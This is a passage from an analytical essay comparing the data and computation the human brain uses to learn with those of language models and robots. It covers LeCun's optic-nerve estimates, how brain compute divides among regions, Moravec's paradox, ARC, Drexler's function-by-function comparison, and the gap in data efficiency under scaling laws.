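LeCun has since used a lower rate. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, quotes him as putting the optic nerve at "about one megabyte per second, give or take", which makes the child's total about 10¹⁴ bytes after generous rounding. He had also raised his figure for the text to 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child's and the model's totals are about equal in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. These changes eliminated the child's fiftyfold lead, but LeCun drew the same conclusion from both versions.

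The table repeats his calculation with other rates, for two eyes and 16,000 waking hours. The last column compares each total with his original 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text.

| Source of the rate | Bytes per second | Bytes by age four | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones (Zheng and Meister) | 4 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1,150 times as much |
| LeCun in 2024 | 2 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times as much |
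| Optic nerve, scaled from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 times as much |
| LeCun's later figure | 10⁶ | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 3 times as much |
| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 1,250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1/280 |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 1.25 | 7 × 10⁷ | 1/280,000 |

The optic nerve is the best place to measure how much data the brain has available to learn from. The brain can't learn from light that the retina has filtered out, and the behavioural rate leaves out everything a person sees without acting on it. Koch and colleagues supply the only rate in the table that comes from recordings of natural scenes. At that rate, a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, somewhat more than the amount of text LeCun first considered. Models have since been trained on more text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*,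 estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and a hundred trillion tokens would be 2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. So LeCun's later claim that the totals are about equal is reasonably accurate for raw data.

### Redundant data

Most of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment earlier, so the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), calls the raw sensory bit rate meaningless. His example is someone sitting in a room and looking at a computer screen. He adds that an AI model can represent an image with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that even small models learn to handle images and sound.

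Counting in tokens reverses LeCun's result. If a child sees one new image every second and each image is worth 300 tokens, the total by the age of four is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the 10¹³ in LeCun's comparison. Dwarkesh Patel similarly estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses from birth to adulthood. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, started from raw sensory rates and got about 31,728 trillion tokens by the age of thirty. The last two estimates differ by at least four orders of magnitude, and the difference in age explains almost none of that gap.

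LeCun accepts that video is redundant and considers this an advantage. In self-supervised learning, the method behind language models, a system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, so it can learn only if the parts are related.

He is right about that, but it makes bits a poor measure for his own argument too. Random static on a television screen carries the most bits of any picture because it is the least predictable, yet nobody could learn anything from it. Koch and colleagues measured lower rates in the retina's output for natural scenes than earlier experiments had found for random flicker, so an eye facing static probably sends the brain more information than an eye facing a garden. A blank wall also teaches nothing, because it is completely predictable. A learner needs regularities that it hasn't yet picked up, and nobody has measured how many of those the optic nerve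 carries.

LeCun's own research programme also assumes that a learner should throw much of the data away. In the podcast he describes a camera panning across a room. A system might predict that there will be a wall, but it can't predict the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. He says that he and his colleagues spent about ten years trying and failing to train systems to predict video in full detail. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss his alternative in *Learning Abstractions*. It is a system that learns an abstract description of a scene, leaving out what it can't predict, and makes its predictions in terms of that description. If people learn this way, most of the 10¹⁵ bytes are detail that they leave out.

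The remaining claim is that looking at and handling objects teaches children things that text leaves out. Fridman and LeCun debated this on grounds that don't depend on how many bytes reach the brain. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, and that the way people use words may hold enough information for a model to reconstruct the physical world. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive, and that tasks such as imagining a rotated bottle don't involve words. He accepted that a machine could learn from a simulated environment.

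Zheng and Meister estimate the contribution of the senses to be much smaller than Branwen does. At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. To the objection that people also learn unconsciously from the millions of images that cross the retina, they respond with an experiment on kittens. Researchers raised the kittens among vertical stripes, so that even when they tilted their heads, they saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. The wiring of their visual cortex changed as a result. Zheng and Meister calculate that a brain that fully adapted to this narrower range learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits.

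A learner may need a great deal of evidence to reach even a two-bit conclusion, however. It also has to discover that the angle of lines is worth tracking, unless evolution has built this in. For LLaMA-3 70B, the evidence is more than 200 times the size of the model. Its 15 trillion training tokens take up about 30 terabytes at LeCun's two bytes each, while its parameters, also at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister's 4 gigabytes is an estimate of what a person retains, so it should be compared with the 140 gigabytes. It doesn't measure how much experience the person needed.

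### Blind and deafblind people

A person born blind receives none of the data in LeCun's calculation. Branwen argues that sensory bandwidth cannot be critical, because blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument about general intelligence. Neither cites a study, but the existence of blind scientists and deaf mathematicians shows that no single one of these senses is indispensable.

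According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers the objection about blind children by pointing to touch. His formula allows a rough test. If touch has 200,000 nerve fibres, a tenth as many as the two optic nerves, and each carries 10 bytes per second, a blind four-year-old would have received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the skin, still six times the text in his original comparison. At the rate per fibre that Koch and colleagues measured in the eye, the total would be about 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes, slightly less than the text. Touch might therefore supply a substantial amount of data, but only a tenth as much as sight, and blind people are not a tenth as intelligent as sighted people. This means that the senses' contribution to intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bytes they deliver.

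The objection is weaker against the claim about content. Blind children handle objects, bump into furniture, hear where sounds come from and find out at once what their actions do, while a model trained only on text does none of this. Blind babies also tend to start reaching and crawling later than sighted babies, which suggests that some early learning is slower through touch and hearing than with sight.

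Deaf children are a better test of whether bandwidth matters. A deaf child whose parents sign can see language all day, so it is doubtful that this child takes in far less language than a hearing child. Dwarkesh Patel assumes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading do take in far less. Deaf children without early access to a sign language often fall behind in language, although their eyes send the brain about as much data as anyone's. The language they miss is a small part of sensory input, but millions of bits per second of other input don't make up for it.

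Helen Keller's case supports the same conclusion. An illness left her deaf and blind at nineteen months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand, and Keller later earned a degree from Radcliffe College. Her senses delivered no more bits after Sullivan arrived than before, but some of those bits were now language from someone trying to teach her. Keller could see and hear before her illness, so her life doesn't show how much a child born deafblind could learn, and one exceptional person is weak evidence about people in general.

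These cases are also hard to apply to machines. Blind people inherit brains that evolved in animals with sight, and those brains may come with useful assumptions about space and solid objects. A machine without such assumptions might need more sensory data than a blind child does, or its designers might have to build the assumptions in.

### Training on what a child sees

Researchers can test the value of a child's visual experience more directly by training a network on it. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and about two years. The researchers trained a network to match the images with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture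 about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Those 61 hours are about 0.4 percent of LeCun's 16,000, so a learner can begin to connect common nouns with objects from very little video. The result is weaker evidence about whether seeing the world improves reasoning, because the test only measured how well the network could name things. The network also watched passively, whereas the child had chosen where to look and what to pick up.

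Branwen lists this study among several in which networks seem to learn about as well as people or animals from the same small amount of data. Another, by Pandey and colleagues (2023), used newborn chicks raised in chambers where they could see only one object. The researchers trained networks on simulated views from inside such a chamber. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from unfamiliar angles. This comparison is unusually fair because both learners had nearly the same visual experience, and it gives no evidence that learning to see requires as much data as language models use.

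Even if seeing is easy to learn, it might make language easier to learn. Frank (2023), a developmental psychologist, estimates that large language models receive three to five orders of magnitude more language than people do, and lists input from several senses as one possible explanation. A child hears "cup" while looking at a cup, whereas a language model has to learn what cups are from sentences about them. Frank also suggests that children benefit from the social exchanges in which they hear much of their language.

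Attempts to give models the same advantage have had disappointing results. Branwen (2024, revised 2025) reports that training on several kinds of data has not substantially changed the exponents of scaling laws, so error falls about as slowly with more data as it did for text alone. In 2024 the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, included a track with images, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. Branwen also reports that training on robot data had not helped models with other tasks, although models trained on text had helped robots a good deal.

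LeCun would not accept these as fair tests. In the podcast he dismissed the usual ways of adding vision to a language model as "hacks", because developers attach an image system to a model already trained on text and never train the combined system on video. The results are good evidence that images do little to improve the data efficiency of the methods developers have tried, but another method might learn more from the same images.

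### The computation it would take

Suppose a machine did have to take in everything a child sees. The rule of thumb for training compute gives the cost. LeCun's highest total, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, is about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens at two bytes each. For a model the size of LLaMA-3 70B, training would take

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 5.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

or about half of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. With the optic-nerve rate from Koch and colleagues, the figure falls to about 2.6 × 10²⁵. The size of the model makes a much larger difference. With the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters of Cotra's brain-sized network, LeCun's total would require about 10³⁰ FLOPs, close to her estimate for the same network with a horizon of one second.

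A lack of computation therefore doesn't explain why no model of the sizes developers already train has learned about the world from a childhood's worth of video. LeCun blames the method, and says in *Learning Abstractions* that self-supervised learning has proved much harder with video than with text. On his view and Byrnes's, the date of human-level AI depends on when researchers find a better learning method, and the number of bytes that pass through the optic nerve doesn't help predict when they will.

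## How perception, movement and problem-solving divide the estimate

Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s covers everything the brain does, including perception and movement. A forecaster interested in a machine that only reads, reasons and writes might subtract the computation that serves those two functions. The amount to subtract depends on how the forecaster divides the brain's computation among its parts.

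### Neurons, mass, energy and synapses

About 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the skull that helps coordinate movement. Azevedo and colleagues counted the brain's neurons in 2009 by breaking tissue down into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives their averages as 86.1 billion neurons for the whole brain and 69 billion for the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex has another 19 percent of the neurons, and all other regions together have less than 1 percent. By mass, however, the cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain and the cerebellum only 10 percent, according to BioNumbers.

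Other counts give different totals but a similar division. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, cites estimates of 21 to 26 billion neurons for the cortex and 101 billion for the cerebellum, which would still put about four-fifths of these neurons in the cerebellum. The number of cortical neurons also varies between individuals, by 100 percent or more in three studies described in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review.

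Most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells, which use little energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared glucose use with neuron counts in six species of rodents and primates. The average cortical neuron used about 17 times as much glucose as the average cerebellar one. Applied to human neuron counts, her averages give 240 micromoles of glucose a minute for the cortex and 60 for the cerebellum, out of 468 for the whole brain. That puts the cerebellum's share at about 13 percent, but it could be 8 or 18 because the averages vary between species. *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* cites estimates for single cells that show a similar gap, with a typical large cortical neuron using about 12 times as much energy as a granule cell to process its inputs.

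Synapses are harder to count, but their number can be roughly estimated. A granule cell receives only about four inputs, whereas a cortical neuron receives thousands. The granule cells send their signals mainly to about 15 to 30 million much larger Purkinje cells, each with up to 200,000 synapses. That comes to about 3 to 6 trillion synapses, compared with about 150 trillion in the cortex, so the cerebellum has around 3 percent of the total.

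The table divides 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in each of these ways.

| Divided by | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum | Rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹² |
| Mass | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Energy | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 9.7 × 10¹⁴, including the rest of the brain | 3 × 10¹³ | counted with the cortex |

The cerebellum's share of the estimate is 27 times as large when divided in proportion to neurons as when divided in proportion to synapses. Carlsmith derived his range from signals arriving at synapses, so dividing it by synapses is the most consistent choice. Energy is a reasonable second choice, because signalling at synapses accounts for most of the brain's energy use. With either of these two methods, leaving out the cerebellum lowers the estimate by less than a fifth.

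Much of the cortex also serves the senses and movement. If half of it does, which is a rough guess, then excluding that half and the cerebellum leaves about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when the estimate is divided by neuron count, or 5 × 10¹⁴ when it is divided by synapse count. This lowers the requirement by a factor of two to ten, which is small compared with the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range.

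### Living without a cerebellum

Elephants are a good reason not to count all neurons equally, because doing so would give an elephant three times a person's computing power. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. They suggest that the extra neurons serve specialised senses and movements, and the trunk is an obvious candidate.

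A few people are born without a cerebellum, the region that normally holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons. In 2014 doctors in China described one of them, a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked alone until she was seven, and she still walked unsteadily and slurred her words. But she understood speech, and she had married and had a daughter. Her case shows that a brain can support language and an independent adult life without a cerebellum.

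A normal cerebellum may still contribute to thought. Her brain developed without one, so other regions may have taken over some of its work, and other people with the condition have had more serious intellectual difficulties. Adults who suffer damage to the cerebellum often have trouble with planning, finding words and spatial reasoning as well as with movement. Brain imaging also links large parts of it to areas of the cortex that are active in language and memory. Herculano-Houzel reports that mammal species with more neurons in the cortex also tend to have more in the cerebellum, which suggests that the two work together. The cerebellum may make thinking faster and smoother, much as it does movement. If so, a machine without an equivalent might still reason, but less fluently.

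### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests much more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been improving at perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, because those that did either badly tended to die. Seeing feels easy only because the brain does the work unconsciously. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it slowly, with a brain that evolved mostly for other purposes.

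In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated the brain at 100 million MIPS, but put a person's ability to carry out arbitrary step-by-step calculations at less than one instruction per second (a millionth of a MIPS). If reasoning were only calculation of this kind, a machine could match it with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power.

Arithmetic takes little computation, but this may not be true of reasoning in general. Moravec himself argued against McCarthy that most human know-how is unconscious, which is a good reason for doubt. A mathematician who senses that one approach to a proof is more promising than another is using unconscious know-how, and nobody knows how much of the brain this takes.

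The paradox itself is also open to doubt. It rests mostly on striking examples, such as chess and walking, and people who cite it tend to ignore tasks that are hard for both people and machines, such as running a company. Machines also have not mastered skills in the reverse order of their evolution. Programs could label photographs about as well as people by around 2015, a decade before they could do research mathematics, although sight is far older. A simpler explanation is that machines improve fastest where developers can write down exact rules, check answers automatically or collect many examples. Chess met these conditions early, and labelling photographs met the last one once millions of labelled images were available online. This explanation does not depend on how much computation the brain devotes to a skill.

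### Abstract puzzles as pictures

Problems that people solve by looking also complicate any division between perception and reasoning. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, such as reflecting a shape or letting blocks fall, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Researchers had usually converted the grids into text for language models, but Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a small image network to turn one picture into another.

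Their network has only 18 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on 400 puzzles, plus extra generated examples of the same rules. They then trained it for about 70 more seconds on each new puzzle's examples, including flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. It solved 54.5 percent of the puzzles in ARC-1, the original version. A combination of two kinds of network solved 60.4 percent, about the same as the 60.2 percent reported for the average person.

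Much of this success came from assumptions about space that the researchers built in: that a grid has two dimensions, that neighbouring squares belong together, and that a pattern remains the same when it moves or changes size. Without these assumptions, a network of the same type solved about 27 percent. To produce the final answer, the network processes 510 versions of the new grid and selects an answer by majority vote. This requires about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or 14 milliseconds of work for a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 70 seconds of extra training require far more computation.

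The approach worked much less well on the harder ARC-2 puzzles, where the single network solved 8.3 percent and the combination 11.1 percent. Language models have also overtaken it on ARC-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5 percent. Vision is therefore only one way to solve such puzzles. But a forecaster can't assume that the visual cortex contributes nothing to reasoning if people use it to see a reflection or a falling block in an abstract problem.

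### Drexler's comparison, function by function

Sharing out a whole-brain figure requires having one. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by starting from individual tasks that programs could do about as well as people. For each task he estimated what share of the brain's activity it would take, and what share of a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the program would use. Such a machine cost about $150,000 in 2017. He then divided one by the other:

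machine's capacity relative to the brain = share of the brain ÷ share of the machine

His calculation for image recognition goes as follows:

1. Google's Inception network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. At ten images a second it needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is 10⁻⁵ of the machine.
2. The visual cortex makes up more than 10 percent of the brain. If Inception's task would occupy 1 percent of the visual cortex, it would take about 10⁻³ of the brain.
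3. Dividing 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁵ gives 100, so the machine has about a hundred times the brain's capacity.

The same method gives a ratio of 1,000 for transcribing speech and 100 for translating a sentence every second. Moravec's retina estimate gives 10 when converted into the same form. Drexler concludes that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's basic capacity. His three ratios put the brain between 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP/s, well below Carlsmith's central figure.

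Each share of the brain is a guess, but Drexler argues that his conclusion holds even if the guesses are far off. For the image comparison to favour the brain, recognition would have to take less than 10⁻⁵ of the brain, or about 860,000 neurons by neuron count. That is small but not absurd, since a honeybee has about a million neurons in its whole brain and can learn to tell pictures of human faces apart. However, nobody has shown that a bee could sort photographs into a thousand categories.

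A more serious weakness is that the ratio depends on which program is used. ResNet-152 needs ten times as much computation per image as Inception, so using it would lower the ratio from 100 to 10, although the brain would be the same. Drexler also had to choose tasks that programs already did well, and these may be the ones that suit computers best. He left out forming long-term memories, which a brain does while it works. His comparison is good evidence that some perceptual and language skills need much less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run, but weaker evidence about planning, dexterity or learning on the job.

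### What a language model uses

Language models extend Drexler's comparison to work that people would call thinking. At two FLOPs for each parameter that a token uses (an "active" parameter),

running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, uses 49 billion parameters for each token. Generating 100 tokens per second takes 2 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 100, or about 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure, even though the model is writing about thirty times faster than a person reads. At a human reading speed of three tokens per second, it would use about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or about 1/3,000 of Carlsmith's figure.

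The formula leaves out the extra compute that long contexts require. Before writing each token, a standard model compares its current position with every earlier token in the text it is working on, which takes about 4 × layers × width × context length FLOPs. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token in each layer. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 7,000 and a context of 100,000 tokens, the comparisons would take 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. Using the parameters takes about 10¹¹, so adding the comparisons would nearly triple the compute needed to run the model. Many newer models reduce this compute by skipping some of the comparisons.

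Parallel attempts can add much more computation. At Mistral Large 4's rate of about 10¹³ FLOP/s for one stream of text, a system that makes 100 attempts at a problem at once and keeps the best one uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as much as Carlsmith's estimate for a whole brain. With 10,000 attempts it uses 10¹⁷. If a machine needs that many attempts to match a mathematician, the figure for a single attempt understates the computation required. The number of attempts needed to match a person varies from task to task.

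### Mathematics and robotics

Mathematics suits this way of working because a program can check a proof written in a formal language, so a model can practise on a vast number of problems and discard its failures without a person reading them. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026, language models were proving results that professional mathematicians had left open.

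Robots have advanced more slowly. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters. The company trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, and it can fold laundry, clear a table and assemble a cardboard box. Nvidia's GR00T N1, from 2025, has about 2 billion parameters, and its training data also included simulated robots and videos of people. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues judged in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (September 2025) that models of this type still could not combine perception and movement with human-like skill.

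A lack of computation explains only part of the difference. If π0 processes about 800 tokens of camera images twice a second, it uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same as Mistral Large 4 writing 100 tokens a second. The estimate for the brain's cerebellum alone is 3 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the table above, so a robot may have somewhat less computation for movement than a person. A mathematical system can spend an hour improving a proof, but a robot that takes a second to react to a slipping glass will drop it, so developers have a reason to keep robot models small. Yet size alone has not been enough. Google's PaLM-E had 562 billion parameters in 2023, and it planned a robot's steps in words while smaller programs controlled the movements.

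The shortage of data is much larger. A person reading three tokens a second would need about 1.4 billion hours to read the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for LLaMA-3 70B, about 140,000 times π0's 10,000 hours. The text was already on the internet and cost almost nothing to collect, whereas somebody has to operate a robot for every hour of recordings. Simulation is cheaper, but simulators reproduce cloth, friction and soft objects poorly.

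Leadholm and colleagues argue that the learning method is at fault, because current systems learn passively from enormous datasets, whereas people learn the shapes of objects by moving their eyes and hands over them. Their alternative, Monty, moves a simulated sensor across an object and records what it finds at each location. After learning 77 household objects, it recognised 98.6 percent of them in familiar positions and 93 percent when they were turned in new directions. It still recognised 73.1 percent when the researchers turned the objects, added noise to the readings and made everything blue. This is good evidence that a learner with built-in assumptions about space can manage with few examples, but little evidence about dexterity, because Monty didn't pick anything up and the simulator could move its sensor straight to any point.

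Data and method are hard to separate as explanations, because a better method would need less data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, not much more than π0's 10,000 hours of recordings, yet can already climb stairs, put on a coat and pour a drink. So 10,000 hours is too little only if the learner needs far more practice than a child does.

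## How much data people and AI systems need to learn

A person hears and reads roughly 10⁸ words by adulthood, while developers train the most capable language models on 10¹³ tokens or more. Self-driving cars also seem to need far more practice than people learning to drive. Some researchers think this gap means a much better learning method exists, and that it might need little computation. Others think people learn quickly mainly because they start with more knowledge and a larger network. In that case, a machine that learned from as little data as a person might need more computation.

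### Counting words

Researchers can rarely record everything a child hears, so they count words in samples and extrapolate. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month. That makes 6 × 10⁷ words by the age of five and about 2 × 10⁸ by twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10⁷ words a year, so a keen reader might reach 4 × 10⁸ by twenty. Where adults talk little, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, or some 3 × 10⁷ by twenty without any reading.

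Other estimates fall within this range. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and see 2,000 words an hour, which gives 2 × 10⁸ words over about 100,000 waking hours. The BabyLM competition uses 100 million words as a round figure for a 13-year-old. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, notes that studies of children under four suggest only tens of millions of words by age twelve. He also lists the training sets of several open models.

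| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Person aged 20, little talk at home, no reading (Frank) | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Child aged 13 (BabyLM) | 10⁸ |
| Person reaching adulthood (Patel) | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Person aged 20, much talk at home, much reading (Frank) | 4 × 10⁸ |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Qwen 3 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 × 10¹³ |

LLaMA-3 70B had about 40,000 times as much text as the keenest reader in the table, and Llama 4 Scout had more than a million times as much as the person at the top of the table. Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, but this affects the ratios much less than which person is chosen for the comparison.

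However, the ratios compare learners with different skills, since a language model learns far more facts than any one person knows. Frank adds that researchers test models on complex reasoning but usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a large gap under matched tests, because adults have read far less than models and pass most of the same tests.

### Learning to drive

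Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and that Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 7 million hours, or 330,000 times the teenager's practice, and Tesla's is about 330 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice.

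These totals overstate how much driving the systems needed in order to learn. The software could already drive when the cars covered many of those miles, and the companies may not have trained on every mile. Newly licensed teenagers also crash much more often than experienced drivers, and a company could hardly run driverless taxis that crashed that often.

The teenager has also spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Patel claims that even counting this experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Tesla's total driving time is about 3,700 times those 90,000 hours, but Waymo's time on the road is only about 75 times as long. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and Patel's claim can be true of Waymo only if these count as data.

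### Whether a larger model would need less data

Patel concludes that people are on a different learning curve from current AI, and that no amount of scaling would therefore make today's models as data-efficient as people. He rejects the objection that evolution did most of the brain's training in advance, arguing that the genome is too small to hold a trained network's parameters.

He also argues that models still need a lot of data after their initial training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but companies hire hundreds of specialists for each skill they want a model to have, even converting old documents into polished Word files. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

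Another objection is that larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses and guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth one parameter, a model twenty times larger might learn as efficiently as a person. He answers with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

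error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose developers have divided a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens so as to make the error as small as possible. His result follows in three steps:

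1. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the best division is the one where raising N by 1 percent would reduce the error exactly as much as raising D by 1 percent. This happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term, so the size term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, of the data term.
2. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears. The total error then stays the same if the data term grows to 1.82 times its former value.
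3. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10, and his step is correct. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refit the same data and got a factor of about 7. Patel also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true only for constants near these. If both exponents were 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed about a thousandfold.

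The twentyfold increase in parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5 and raise training compute by a factor of 4.4. The formula predicts even worse results at the scale of a human childhood. A model with unlimited parameters trained on 200 million tokens would have the same error as a compute-optimal model with about 70 million parameters trained on 1.7 billion tokens. That compute-optimal model would be smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

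This prediction extrapolates far beyond the models to which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The prediction also assumes that every token is new. Knoche cites a finding that four passes over the same text can be almost as good as one pass over four times as much text. If that saving multiplied fully with the saving from unlimited parameters, the data needed would fall about 34-fold, leaving a gap of more than a thousandfold.

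The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same. Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous networks on small, varied datasets with unusually large corrections after each batch. He expects such a network to perform poorly until late in training and then to generalise much better than current models. He thinks the idea is unlikely to work, but if it did, the Chinchilla constants would not apply. Patel's calculation is good evidence that enlarging current models won't close the gap, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to find a better method.

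The calculation also cannot place people on the same scale. The error in the formula measures how well a model predicts the next token, and Branwen notes that even GPT-2 seems to do this better than people. No amount of reading gets a person's error as low as a frontier model's, so the amount of data a person would need to match it is undefined.

### Small models trained on a lot of data

The factor of 8.5 applies only to compute-optimal models. Extra parameters help more when a model is too small for its data, and developers often train such models because they are cheap to run. LLaMA-3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla rule of thumb. For that model, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 12 with the original constants, or 33 with the revised ones.

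Knoche thinks model size matters most in self-driving, because the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. He counts about 150 trillion synapses in the brain, nearly 5,000 times as many. If driving follows a similar law, self-driving companies have to make up for a small model with a lot of data.

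Under the formula, this effect could be large. If limited size causes nine-tenths of a driving model's avoidable error and β = 0.28, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700. The nine-tenths is invented, and the constants for driving may be quite different. Knoche's explanation is therefore plausible for cars, but for language models size accounts for only one or two of the five orders of magnitude.

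Byrnes rejects the view that the brain is a gigantic language model, though he agrees that the view is consistent and would explain both the brain's efficiency and the absence of AGI. He rejects it because brains differ from language models in other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

### What people know before they start

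The most dramatic comparisons are also between an experienced person and a network that starts with random parameters. Knoche describes driving lessons as a brief adjustment at the end of a training run of nearly two decades. In statistical terms, people have better priors (assumptions they bring to a new task), so they can rule out most possibilities before seeing any data.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such assumptions help by removing familiar cues from a video game. According to Knoche, they drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, added distracting blocks, and used textures to hide which surfaces and ladders a player could use. In other versions, they made things that worked alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side. Each change slowed people substantially. Masking the main clues about objects all at once raised the time needed to finish from under two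 minutes to more than twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves.

Dubey and colleagues also used a smaller, related game to test a learning program that explores out of something like curiosity. Removing the meanings of objects, their prominence, or the clues to their use hardly affected the program, because it did not rely on them, but it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

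Knowledge of familiar objects therefore gave the human players at least a tenfold advantage. This is a small part of the gap in language, but it is a low estimate of the total value of priors. Even in the hardest version, the players knew that objects persist and that one thing causes another, and they could see and control the game from the start.

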